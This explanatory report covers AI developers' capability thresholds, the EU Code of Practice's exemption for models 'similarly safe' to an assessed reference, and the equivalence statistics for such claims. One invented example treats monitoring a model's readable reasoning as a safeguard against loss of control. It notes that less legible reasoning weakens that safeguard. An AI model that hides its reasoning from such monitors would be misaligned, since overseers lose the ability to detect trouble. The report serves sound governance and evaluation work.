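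Anthropic kept a number in one place, its threshold for automated AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. This measures a rate rather than the size of a single step. Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiple, because two years' growth has to fit into one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so double the pace would be about an 81-fold gain. The equivalent figure in the 2025 policy was 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

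Anthropic has had to clarify even this number more than once. In April 2026 it explained that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. In the same revision it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

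### What each yardstick can miss

Raw training computation is the easiest quantity to define, but it can easily mislead. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A rule based on computation alone would have counted GPT-5 as a step backwards. OpenAI probably focused on post-training a smaller model, which fits thezvi's account of the company's progress in those years. OpenAI does not publish these figures, so the estimate could be wrong, but training computation can mislead even if it is.

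Effective compute accounts for better pretraining algorithms, but it can miss later gains if staff measure it on the pretrained model, as Anthropic planned to. To cover those gains, Anthropic added a threshold based on calendar time, because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of post-training improvements more precisely.

A fixed time interval has the opposite weakness, because it stays the same however fast capabilities improve. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, so tracking computation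 alone would not have revealed the change. At 1.9 times the old speed, six months brings as much progress as more than eleven months did before, so a six-month rule that was reasonable in 2024 would have become almost twice as loose.

Benchmark points are a more direct yardstick because they measure what a model can do, but they understate gains near the top of the scale. A model that goes from 94% to 98% on a test has gained only 4 points but fails a third as often as before. If the last few questions have faulty answer keys, a much better model may not gain any points. Averages also hide jumps. If a new model gains 40 points on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and none on nine other tests, the average rises by only 4 points, and a rule that flags average gains of 5 points would miss the jump.

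Scores also depend on how hard testers work to draw out a model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons before it answers) and best-of-N (testers take the best of several attempts). The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underrated its models.

A more intuitive measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached a checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company would then begin testing for its full automated-research thresholds and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly so. But tasks of up to eight hours can't distinguish a model that can do a day's work from one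 that can do a month's, and success in software is weak evidence of ability in laboratory work.

Comparing models only by the length of task they complete half the time can also miss improvements in reliability. Suppose two models each complete half of all four-hour tasks, but the older one completes 80% of one-hour tasks and the newer one 99%. If a person splits a ten-hour project into ten one-hour steps that must all succeed, the older model finishes the project 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time, and the newer one 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

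Only expert judgement can weigh all of this together, along with evidence that no test covers, but informed people looking at similar evidence disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Precise measurement would not have settled the matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires, and its confidence interval extends well to either side.

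Insiders can also misjudge a step's size because gains in their own productivity may not speed up research by as much. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, individual output had risen twelvefold while the pace of progress had less than doubled. Anthropic's policy notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Self-reports are also prone to exaggeration, so the true productivity gain may be smaller.

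Experts sometimes conclude that a threshold has been crossed without identifying a model that crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model did not meet the automated-research threshold. In a share-offering document filed the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with its predecessor could not have produced the second conclusion.

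Each measure can miss some jumps, so a developer that wants to catch them should act when any one measure shows a large step, even if the others don't.

### Why developers moved from numbers to words

Objections to numerical rules came largely from experience in applying them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required evaluations every three months to account for post-training gains. A year later, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and said the delay had produced better evaluations. It doubled the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

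The first policy had also asked for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model which passed its tests would remain below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Such a buffer would justify a fourfold step, because if the last assessed model is at least a factor of six below the threshold, its successor cannot cross it with a fourfold increase, and the developer has a factor of 1.5 to spare. But Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer and kept the fourfold trigger, asking staff for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of testing. After that, the trigger determined how often Anthropic tested, without a measured margin to justify it.

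Anthropic gave broader reasons when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. It could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold, so it preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems were safe. An earlier entry in the policy's changelog says that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. These are good reasons not to fix the content of a safety test years ahead, but weaker reasons to have no numerical threshold for when to test, because a crude number can work tolerably well for that purpose even if it measures danger badly.

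Critics complain that words bind a company less than numbers do. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle and that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic itself conceded that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The three-day delay shows what a number adds, since Anthropic could admit to being late only because the policy contained a date, and a test of whether a model is "significantly" more capable sets no deadline. But outsiders could never check the fourfold rule, because effective compute depends on training details that companies keep secret. The number mainly helped employees, auditors and board members, who could ask what the figure was.

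A developer could combine the two by setting a number that always triggers an assessment, and letting staff order one below that number but never waive one above it. Anthropic's rule worked this way in 2024 and 2025, and the drawback was an occasional assessment that turned out to be unnecessary. In October 2024 the company said that the lack of a buffer posed minimal risk as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Informal forecasts based on the old pace are least reliable when the pace changes, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled two years later.

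## How does the EU Code of Practice decide that a model is close enough to a safe one?

Developers mainly use their own rules to decide when a new model differs enough from an old one to need more attention. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also covers cases where a new model is similar enough to an old one to need less. Under Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter, a developer must first find an older model that qualifies as a safe reference model, then justify calling the new one a "similarly safe or safer model" by comparison.

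The Code is voluntary. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and developers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to showing compliance in that area.

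### The comparison already in the law

The Code's safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act identifies partly by comparing models with one another. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can also be classified as having systemic risk if it has a significant impact on the market for other reasons. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

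Because Article 3(64) names no date, its baseline rises as the most advanced models improve. An unchanged model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may fall well short of the best models of 2026. Taken alone, the definition would let a dangerous capability stop counting as high-impact once better models had made it ordinary.

Two other rules limit this effect. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and that threshold does not rise when better models appear. Signatories must also examine four risks for every model the chapter covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

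A provider first compares its model with the most advanced models to see whether the heavier duties apply, and may then compare it with a safe reference model to see whether some of those duties can be dropped. The answer to both questions can easily be yes, for instance when a company releases a second model about as capable as its assessed flagship.

### Which older models can serve as the reference

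A safe reference model has to meet three conditions, and a signatory checks them separately for each systemic risk.

The first condition is that the reference model was on the market before the chapter was published, or that its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

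The second condition is that the signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the older model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code lets signatories assume they have this visibility for their own models, and for someone else's model if they have everything they would need to assess it fully themselves, including the weights.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable. For example, if criminals used the model in a serious attack last month, its developer can't rely on a report from last year that found its risks acceptable.

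The history condition may also prevent a developer from comparing model C with model B if B itself received lighter treatment for resembling model A. If B came out after July 2025, it must have completed the full assessment to serve as a reference, which is doubtful if its developer skipped outside testing because of the resemblance. Appendix 2 refers to such omissions as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which supports the stricter reading that B does not qualify, but the Code does not explicitly rule out such comparisons.

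### When a new model counts as similarly safe

With a reference in hand, the signatory turns to the new model and again has three conditions to meet for each risk.

The signatory must not reasonably foresee any risk scenario for the new model that is materially different from those for the safe model. A risk scenario is an account of how harm could come about, such as a novice using the model to plan the release of a toxin. The signatory must complete the chapter's risk-identification process before making this judgement, so it can't assume that the old scenarios still apply.

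The signatory then runs "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick, mostly automated tests that must still be state of the art and relevant to the risk. On each one, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard a minor increase in capability if it brings no material increase in risk.

The word "all" prevents the signatory from hiding a jump in one field inside an average, but it also makes some tolerance necessary. If testers ran the old model and an exact copy of it on five independent benchmarks, each long enough to make ties rare, chance would put the copy ahead on each benchmark about half the time. The copy would avoid scoring higher on any of the five only about once in 32 attempts.

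The third condition covers differences that benchmarks miss. For example, two models may have identical scores even though only one can operate a computer. The condition requires that there be no known difference between the models that the signatory could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. Relevant characteristics include architecture, tendencies, tool access and safeguards.

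Signatories must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference. The margin applies to the benchmark scores, the known differences and the visibility condition. It offsets the scoring rule's tolerance for negligible differences. Suppose the reference solves 40% of a set of tasks and the new model solves 42%. One company regards three points as negligible and grants the status. A more cautious company refuses it because the reference's true score might be three points lower, at 37%, which would make the gap five points. Appendix 2 gives no figure for either the tolerance or the margin, and testing whether two scores are equal is a separate statistical problem.

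For these comparisons, "model" means one version of a model. A developer usually has several, including a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. If testers compared the new model's public version with the old model's helpful-only version, the new one would look harmless because it refused to answer. Signatories have to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which calls for thorough elicitation at least as good as what the relevant misusers could manage. A test that counted refusals as inability would not meet that standard.

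### What the status spares a developer

A model that qualifies as "similarly safe" gets lighter treatment, but it stays within the chapter's scope and its developer must still assess it.

| Duty | What the signatory is spared | Scope of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | It need not bring in outside evaluators | The risk for which the model has the status |
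| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | It need not give them access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The risk for which the model has the status |
| Updated Model Report every six months for its most capable models (Measure 7.6) | It can skip the routine update | Only if the model has the status for every risk identified |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | It need not publish one | The model, with no mention of individual risks |
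| Public summary of the safety framework (Measure 10.2) | It need not publish one | Only if all the signatory's models have the status |

The first two exemptions probably help a signatory most. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so outside testing can take about a month, plus the time needed to find evaluators and agree terms. After release, the signatory would ordinarily have to let outsiders examine the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It could delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in unusual circumstances.

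The exemption from the six-monthly update will matter less often, because that update applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. A model that scores no higher than its reference will often not be one of them.

Even when a model qualifies as close enough to a safe one, the signatory must still carry out its own evaluations, protect the model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, that report must justify how the older model meets the conditions for a reference and how the new one meets the conditions for similarity. If no outside evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to explain that too. The signatory must still revise the report if the case for accepting the risks weakens materially.

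### One invented model and four risks

Suppose a company released a large model, Flagship, in February 2026 after a full assessment. In September it wants to release Compact, a smaller model that costs a tenth as much to run. The company developed Flagship itself, so it can assume it has enough visibility into it. Nothing has happened since February to cast doubt on Flagship. Flagship therefore qualifies as the reference for all four listed risks.

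The company runs five benchmarks with 2,000 tasks each, which gives a margin of error of about three points on the difference in each score. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk | Benchmark | Flagship | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Troubleshooting laboratory work | 54% | 47% |
| Cyberattacks | Finding software flaws | 38% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks | Turning flaws into working attacks | 22% | 15% |
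| Loss of control | Completing long tasks unsupervised | 31% | 25% |
| Manipulation | Persuading simulated people | 58% | 58% |

Compact is clearly weaker than Flagship in the weapons domain. It has the same filters and similar customers, and the company can foresee no new way for it to cause harm, so it qualifies as similarly safe.

Compact averages 29.5% on the two cyber benchmarks, slightly below Flagship's 30%, but it is six points better at finding flaws. The company would struggle to defend calling this a minor increase with no material effect on risk, because an attacker can run Compact ten times as often as Flagship for the same money. The company therefore brings in outside evaluators for cyberattacks.

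The judgment is less obvious for the risk of loss of control. Compact scores lower than Flagship, but much of its reasoning is unreadable, while Flagship writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which the company monitors for signs of trouble. Because the two models are known to differ in this safeguard, Compact does not qualify as similarly safe for this risk. Elsewhere, the chapter mentions less legible reasoning as an example of what the AI Office needs to know to judge whether protections work.

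The two models' manipulation scores are equal, with a three-point margin of error. The company treats that margin as negligible and counts the new model as close enough to the safe one, but the AI Office might think a larger sample is needed because the new model could be three points more persuasive.

Compact therefore needs outside testing for two of its four risks. It is unclear whether the company must publish a summary of its Model Report, because Measure 10.2 mentions models with the status but doesn't explain what happens when a model has it for only some risks. The cautious choice is to publish. If the company later puts Compact into a free companionship app with millions of lonely users, a new manipulation scenario becomes foreseeable and Compact loses the second exemption.

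### If the reference stops being safe

A model can stop counting as a safe reference if a serious incident or a new test gives grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer of any model that relied on it then has six months either to find another suitable safe reference or to apply every duty in the chapter, including any parts of the full assessment it skipped.

Six months is a long time when a company may release its next model sooner. Suppose investigators find in January that Flagship has helped someone build a weapon. The company could keep selling Compact until July without letting outside evaluators test whether it can also help build weapons, even though the company's main evidence for Compact's safety was its similarity to Flagship.

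The company would still have obligations during the six months. Samwald and colleagues define "similar models" to include safe reference models, and they give a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. If the incident materially undermined the company's case for Compact, the company would have to revise that case within a reasonable time. It would also have to keep the risks acceptable in the meantime, which could mean adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. The six months apply to the exemptions, so they mainly delay outside scrutiny.

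### The separate exemption for open-weight competition

The chapter's security duties use a separate comparison. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download.

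This is a much looser test than the one in Appendix 2. The open-weight model doesn't have to be safe, and nobody needs to have assessed it. Commitment 6 specifies no benchmarks, safety margin or review by type of risk. The developer need not have studied the open model closely, although it would have trouble defending the exemption if it hadn't. The test is stricter only in requiring the new model to be "inferior", so a model equal to the best open one does not qualify.

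It is also unclear how to treat a mixed result. A closed model might be weaker than an open one at science and general reasoning but better at breaking into computers. A company could call it inferior overall, but a thief may want it for its hacking ability. The commitment is meant to keep risks from theft acceptable, so the sensible reading is that a closed model counts as inferior only if a single open model is better at everything relevant to a systemic risk.

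Because the best open-weight model can only improve, a closed model that qualifies will keep qualifying unless its own capabilities grow, and more closed models will qualify every year. The exemption makes sense for theft but less for sabotage, because an attacker who secretly alters a popular chatbot can harm its users even if better models are available for free. An exempt developer doesn't have to check training data for signs of tampering, as the security measures otherwise require, but must still address any systemic risk from tampering under the chapter's other commitments.

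### Why the drafters allowed the exemptions

The main reason is proportionality, which the AI Act also requires. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that they "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". If a company has spent two months testing a large model and then produces a weaker version of it, repeating all the tests would reveal little, and the staff could do more for safety by examining the next large model.

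Outside evaluators are also scarce. The Code allows a signatory that can't find qualified ones to proceed if it searched early enough and took the added uncertainty into account. The AI Office has since been working on stricter qualification standards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the companies they test. Stricter standards could further reduce the number of qualified evaluators, at least at first, which would make it more important to use them where they are most likely to find something.

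Concern about wasted effort goes back to the early drafts. In a submission on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the prominence of weapons and cyberattacks (CDT, 2024). It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much risk in these areas beyond that of existing technologies, and thought that concentrating on them would be a poor use of companies' limited capacity. Its view of the risk now looks wrong for cyberattacks, since OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level. The concern about capacity is still reasonable, and the independent experts who led the drafting kept the disputed risks but reduced the work on individual models.

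By March 2025, the drafters had also decided against key performance indicators, the measurable targets that organisations often use to check whether people are keeping commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. It is unclear when the similarly safe test entered the drafts, or whether anyone proposed a numerical margin for it.

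### Objections to the design

The clause on older models is the easiest to criticise, because a model that was on sale before 10 July 2025 meets the history condition even if its developer never assessed it for the risk in question. The clause did solve a practical problem. No model could have completed the Code's process on the day the Code appeared, so without the clause there would have been no reference models. But time on the market without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since three such years can't rule out a high yearly risk.

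The clause on references from before July 2025 mainly helps smaller and cheaper models that match the leading models of that time. A leading model of 2026 will usually be too capable to use such a reference, because its scores must not exceed the reference's. The smaller models can still be dangerous, especially if the older model relied on safeguards that the newer one lacks, although the condition about known differences should cover that case.

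The clause also has no end date, so it will outlast its original purpose. The AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and by then signatories should have assessed any older models they still sell. The drafters could have ended the clause on the same date.

Critics could also object that the visibility rule favours established companies. A signatory with an assessed flagship can use it as the reference for a whole family of smaller models. A newcomer releasing its first large model has no reference model of its own, and rivals are unlikely to share their weights. The newcomer could use an open-weight model, but a recent one qualifies only if the AI Office has received its Model Report. Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have no obligation under it to send one. Their models from before July 2025 can still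 qualify under the clause on older models.

The visibility rule is still sound, because a company can't properly test a rival's model through its public product. The drafters accepted an uneven effect on competition to avoid unreliable comparisons. Smaller firms can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, which may offset some of the disadvantage.

A subtler weakness is that the conditions depend on what the signatory knows. It must have no "known" differences that would raise the risk and must not "reasonably foresee" a new scenario. A company that investigates less will know of fewer differences. Wilful ignorance should not work, because the word "reasonably" sets a minimum standard and the safety margin is supposed to grow when information is lacking. Still, requiring positive evidence of similarity would be safer. The duty to justify the status in the Model Report goes some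 way towards that.

The signatory first decides for itself whether a model is close enough to a safe one, without needing the AI Office's approval. It can provide its Model Report as late as the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report need not include the justification for the model's status, so the public might have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office reads why the company skipped outside testing. Outside evaluators who might have spotted an error won't have been guaranteed access to the model.

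Such errors are harder to prove because the Code gives no numbers. "Negligible", "minor", "material" and "sufficiently wide" all depend on judgement, and the company making the judgement benefits if it finds the models similar. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over, because providers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them.

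Her idea would suit Appendix 2. A signatory could fix a margin for each benchmark before running it and put the figure in the Model Report. The margins should differ between benchmarks, because a two-point gap may mean nothing on a test of general knowledge but a lot on a test of building a weapon. The AI Office could then compare the margins different companies chose and question the loosest. The Code does not explicitly require companies to set margins this way, but nothing in it prevents them from doing so.

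### What has happened since publication

As of late November 2026, no AI Office guidance on Appendix 2 was publicly known, nor was any published summary or enforcement step that relied on it. Such documents may exist, but many would be hard to find because a company explains its use of the status in a Model Report that goes to the AI Office, and the status excuses it from publishing a summary. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code, but the Code would not require OpenAI to name any model that had received lighter treatment.

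The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the chapter, the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and law, the purpose of each rule, and the principle of proportionality. The same approach to Appendix 2 would probably tie "negligible" to the effect on risk, since the chapter's recitals call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Defining "negligible" as a fixed number of points would fit that purpose poorly.

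The closest official statement concerns a different comparison, with a competitor's unsafe model. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed clauses that let a company respond to such a model by going further itself. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The trade publication Digital Magazin noted in *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* that the AI Office had not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. Appendix 2 avoids much of that difficulty because it requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, which companies seldom have about a rival's model.

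Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena describes. It could therefore obtain the benchmark results behind a similarity claim and repeat the tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If such questioning gave reasonable grounds to believe that a model's risks were unacceptable, that model could no longer serve as a safe reference, and the six months would begin for every model that relied on it.

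## How can a developer show that a new model is no more capable than the reference?

A developer that wants lighter treatment for a new model has to show that the model makes no important gain over the reference. The EU Code accepts benchmark scores no higher than the reference's "within a negligible margin of error" but leaves the statistics to the company. Medical researchers have long had methods for testing this kind of claim, because the maker of a cheaper drug often needs to show that the drug works about as well as the established one. AI researchers now use the same methods to compare models.

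### Why a missing difference is weak evidence

To test whether two scores differ, researchers usually calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw if the models were equal. If the answer is less than 5%, they call the gap statistically significant. A gap that isn't significant may mean that the models are equal or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

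Suppose the reference solves 30 of 50 problems, and the new model solves 38 of another 50 similar problems. The new model is 16 percentage points ahead, at 76% against 60%, but the gap is not statistically significant. If regulators accepted a non-significant gap as proof that the models are similar, a developer could exempt almost any model by testing it on fewer problems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against this reading.

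In a very large test, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen. So if a company had to show "no significant difference", it would be more likely to succeed with careless testing than with careful testing.

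Published claims of similarity can be vague where the stakes are lower. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (a copy that stores its weights less precisely and so costs less to run) performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal performance, and 10 gave no number at all. Singh does not call any of the claims false. Five of the sources reported too little for a numerical check, and only one of the other 11 used fewer questions than a 2-point margin would typically require.

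### Testing against a margin

An equivalence margin is the largest difference between two models that testers will still treat as no difference. Testers have to set it before the test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, calls a method non-inferior if it is worse than another by less than the margin, or not worse at all. It calls two methods equivalent if neither beats the other by more than the margin.

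For dangerous capabilities such as making weapons, a worse model is not a concern, so the developer only has to show that the new model isn't better than the reference by more than the margin. This is the reverse of a drug trial that checks whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Testers estimate the gain and calculate its upper confidence bound, which is roughly the largest true gain that fits the data. The model passes only if the bound is below the margin. With a one-sided 95% bound, a model whose true gain equals the margin will pass about one time in 20.

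A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always pick one wide enough to pass. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also advises basing the margin on a practical criterion rather than a round number. Suppose the reference scores 60% on a laboratory test, a full assessment found that it gives novices little help, and experts think the help would become serious at about 70%. A 10-point margin would let the new model reach that dangerous level and still count as similar. With a 3-point margin, the new model could score no higher than 63% and still count as similar.

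### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose the reference model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly (60%) and the new model answers 310 (62%). If testers treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse to 8 points better.

Much of that uncertainty comes from the luck of which questions are in the test, and both models faced the same questions. A paired comparison therefore uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are 50 of these, or 10% of the test, a 2-point gain means the new model solved 30 that the reference missed and missed 20 that the reference solved. The standard error of the gain is √((0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 500), or about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval narrows to 2 points plus or minus 2.8.

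That interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. It includes zero, so a company that relied on a significance test would declare the models similar. But the one-sided upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 1.41, or about 4.3 points, so the new model fails with a 3-point margin. This failure leaves open whether the new model is more capable.

Testing for a difference and testing against a margin are separate checks, so there are four possible results. In the invented cases below, the margin is 3 points, and the upper end of each 90% interval is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

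| Conclusion | 90% interval for the gain | Significant difference? | Gain shown to be under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | −0.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Better, but by too little to matter | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear (the 500-question example) | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | No |
| More capable | 4.0 to 8.0 | Yes | No |

Two scores can show a real difference and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, checked whether 12 models did equally well in both languages, with a margin of 10 points. Paired tests found a real difference for four models, but no gap was larger than 4.8 points, so all 12 counted as equivalent. The 10-point margin suited that purpose because it matched the benchmark's tolerance for variation in puzzle difficulty.

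When the result is unclear, testers can still report the smallest margin at which the model would have passed, as *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) does for each pair of systems it compares. In the example, that margin is 4.3 points, so a regulator who considers a 5-point difference harmless could accept the model, but one who insists on a 3-point margin could not.

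### How many questions it takes

The company needs about 6.2 × *d* ÷ *m*² paired questions, where *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree and *m* is the margin. The 6.2 reflects a 95% bound and 80% power, so an equal model would pass four times in five. With 10% disagreement and a 3-point margin, the company needs about 690 paired questions. With separate samples, it would need about 3,300 questions for each model. With the original 500 paired questions, an equal model would fail about one time in three.

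Singh uses this formula for two-sided equivalence, where testers must also show that the new model isn't much worse. The formula underestimates the number of questions needed for that, because the model has to pass both tests. Two-sided equivalence would take about 950 questions in this example.

The figure of 690 is also correct only if the two models are equally capable. If the new model is truly one point better, the company needs about 1,550 questions to show that the gain is under three points. If it is two points weaker, about 250 are enough. A company with a small, clearly weaker model can therefore make its case with few questions, and a company needs a large test mainly when its model is slightly better than the reference.

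The number of questions needed depends just as much on how often the two models disagree. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found a median disagreement of 12%. A separately trained successor will probably disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy disagrees with its original. At 30% disagreement, the company would need about 2,060 questions. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on 48% of questions and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

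Models with identical scores can still differ in capability. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model newly failed 17% of the questions and newly passed another 17%. A new model could likewise lose some basic chemistry and gain the steps for stabilising a toxin without changing its total score. The developer should therefore examine the disagreements one by one, and Singh recommends publishing results for every question so that outsiders can do so too.

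These sample sizes are minimums because they treat every question as independent. If 500 questions are really 100 problems in five wordings each, the test provides much less information than 500 independent questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole problems instead of single wordings. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. An error of that size in the example would raise the upper bound from 4.3 points to between 5.9 and 7.8.

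Testers can recover some precision by asking each question several times. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty.

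### Many benchmarks at once

A developer rarely relies on one benchmark. If the rule were that the new model must score no higher than the reference on any of ten independent benchmarks, an equally capable model would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of passing, or about 1 in 1,000. Real benchmarks overlap, so the chance would be somewhat higher, but the rule would still reject nearly every model that should pass.

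Allowing a margin fixes this, but it matters how the margin is applied. Suppose each benchmark has 500 questions with 10% disagreement, and the rule allows the new model to score up to 3 points higher than the reference. An equal model then passes all ten benchmarks about 84% of the time, but a model that is truly 3 points better on one benchmark has an even chance of passing that benchmark. Requiring the upper confidence bound on the difference to stay below 3 points cuts that chance to 5%, but it requires more questions. An equal model with an 80% chance of passing each benchmark has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,500 questions per benchmark.

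Researchers who look for differences on many benchmarks usually apply a stricter standard for significance, since some gaps will appear by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in one public ranking were no longer significant after such a correction. This correction suits a company claiming that its model is ahead, but it would hide real gains when a company claims that its model is no more capable. A developer that has to pass on every benchmark needs no correction, because each extra benchmark only makes a false pass less likely.

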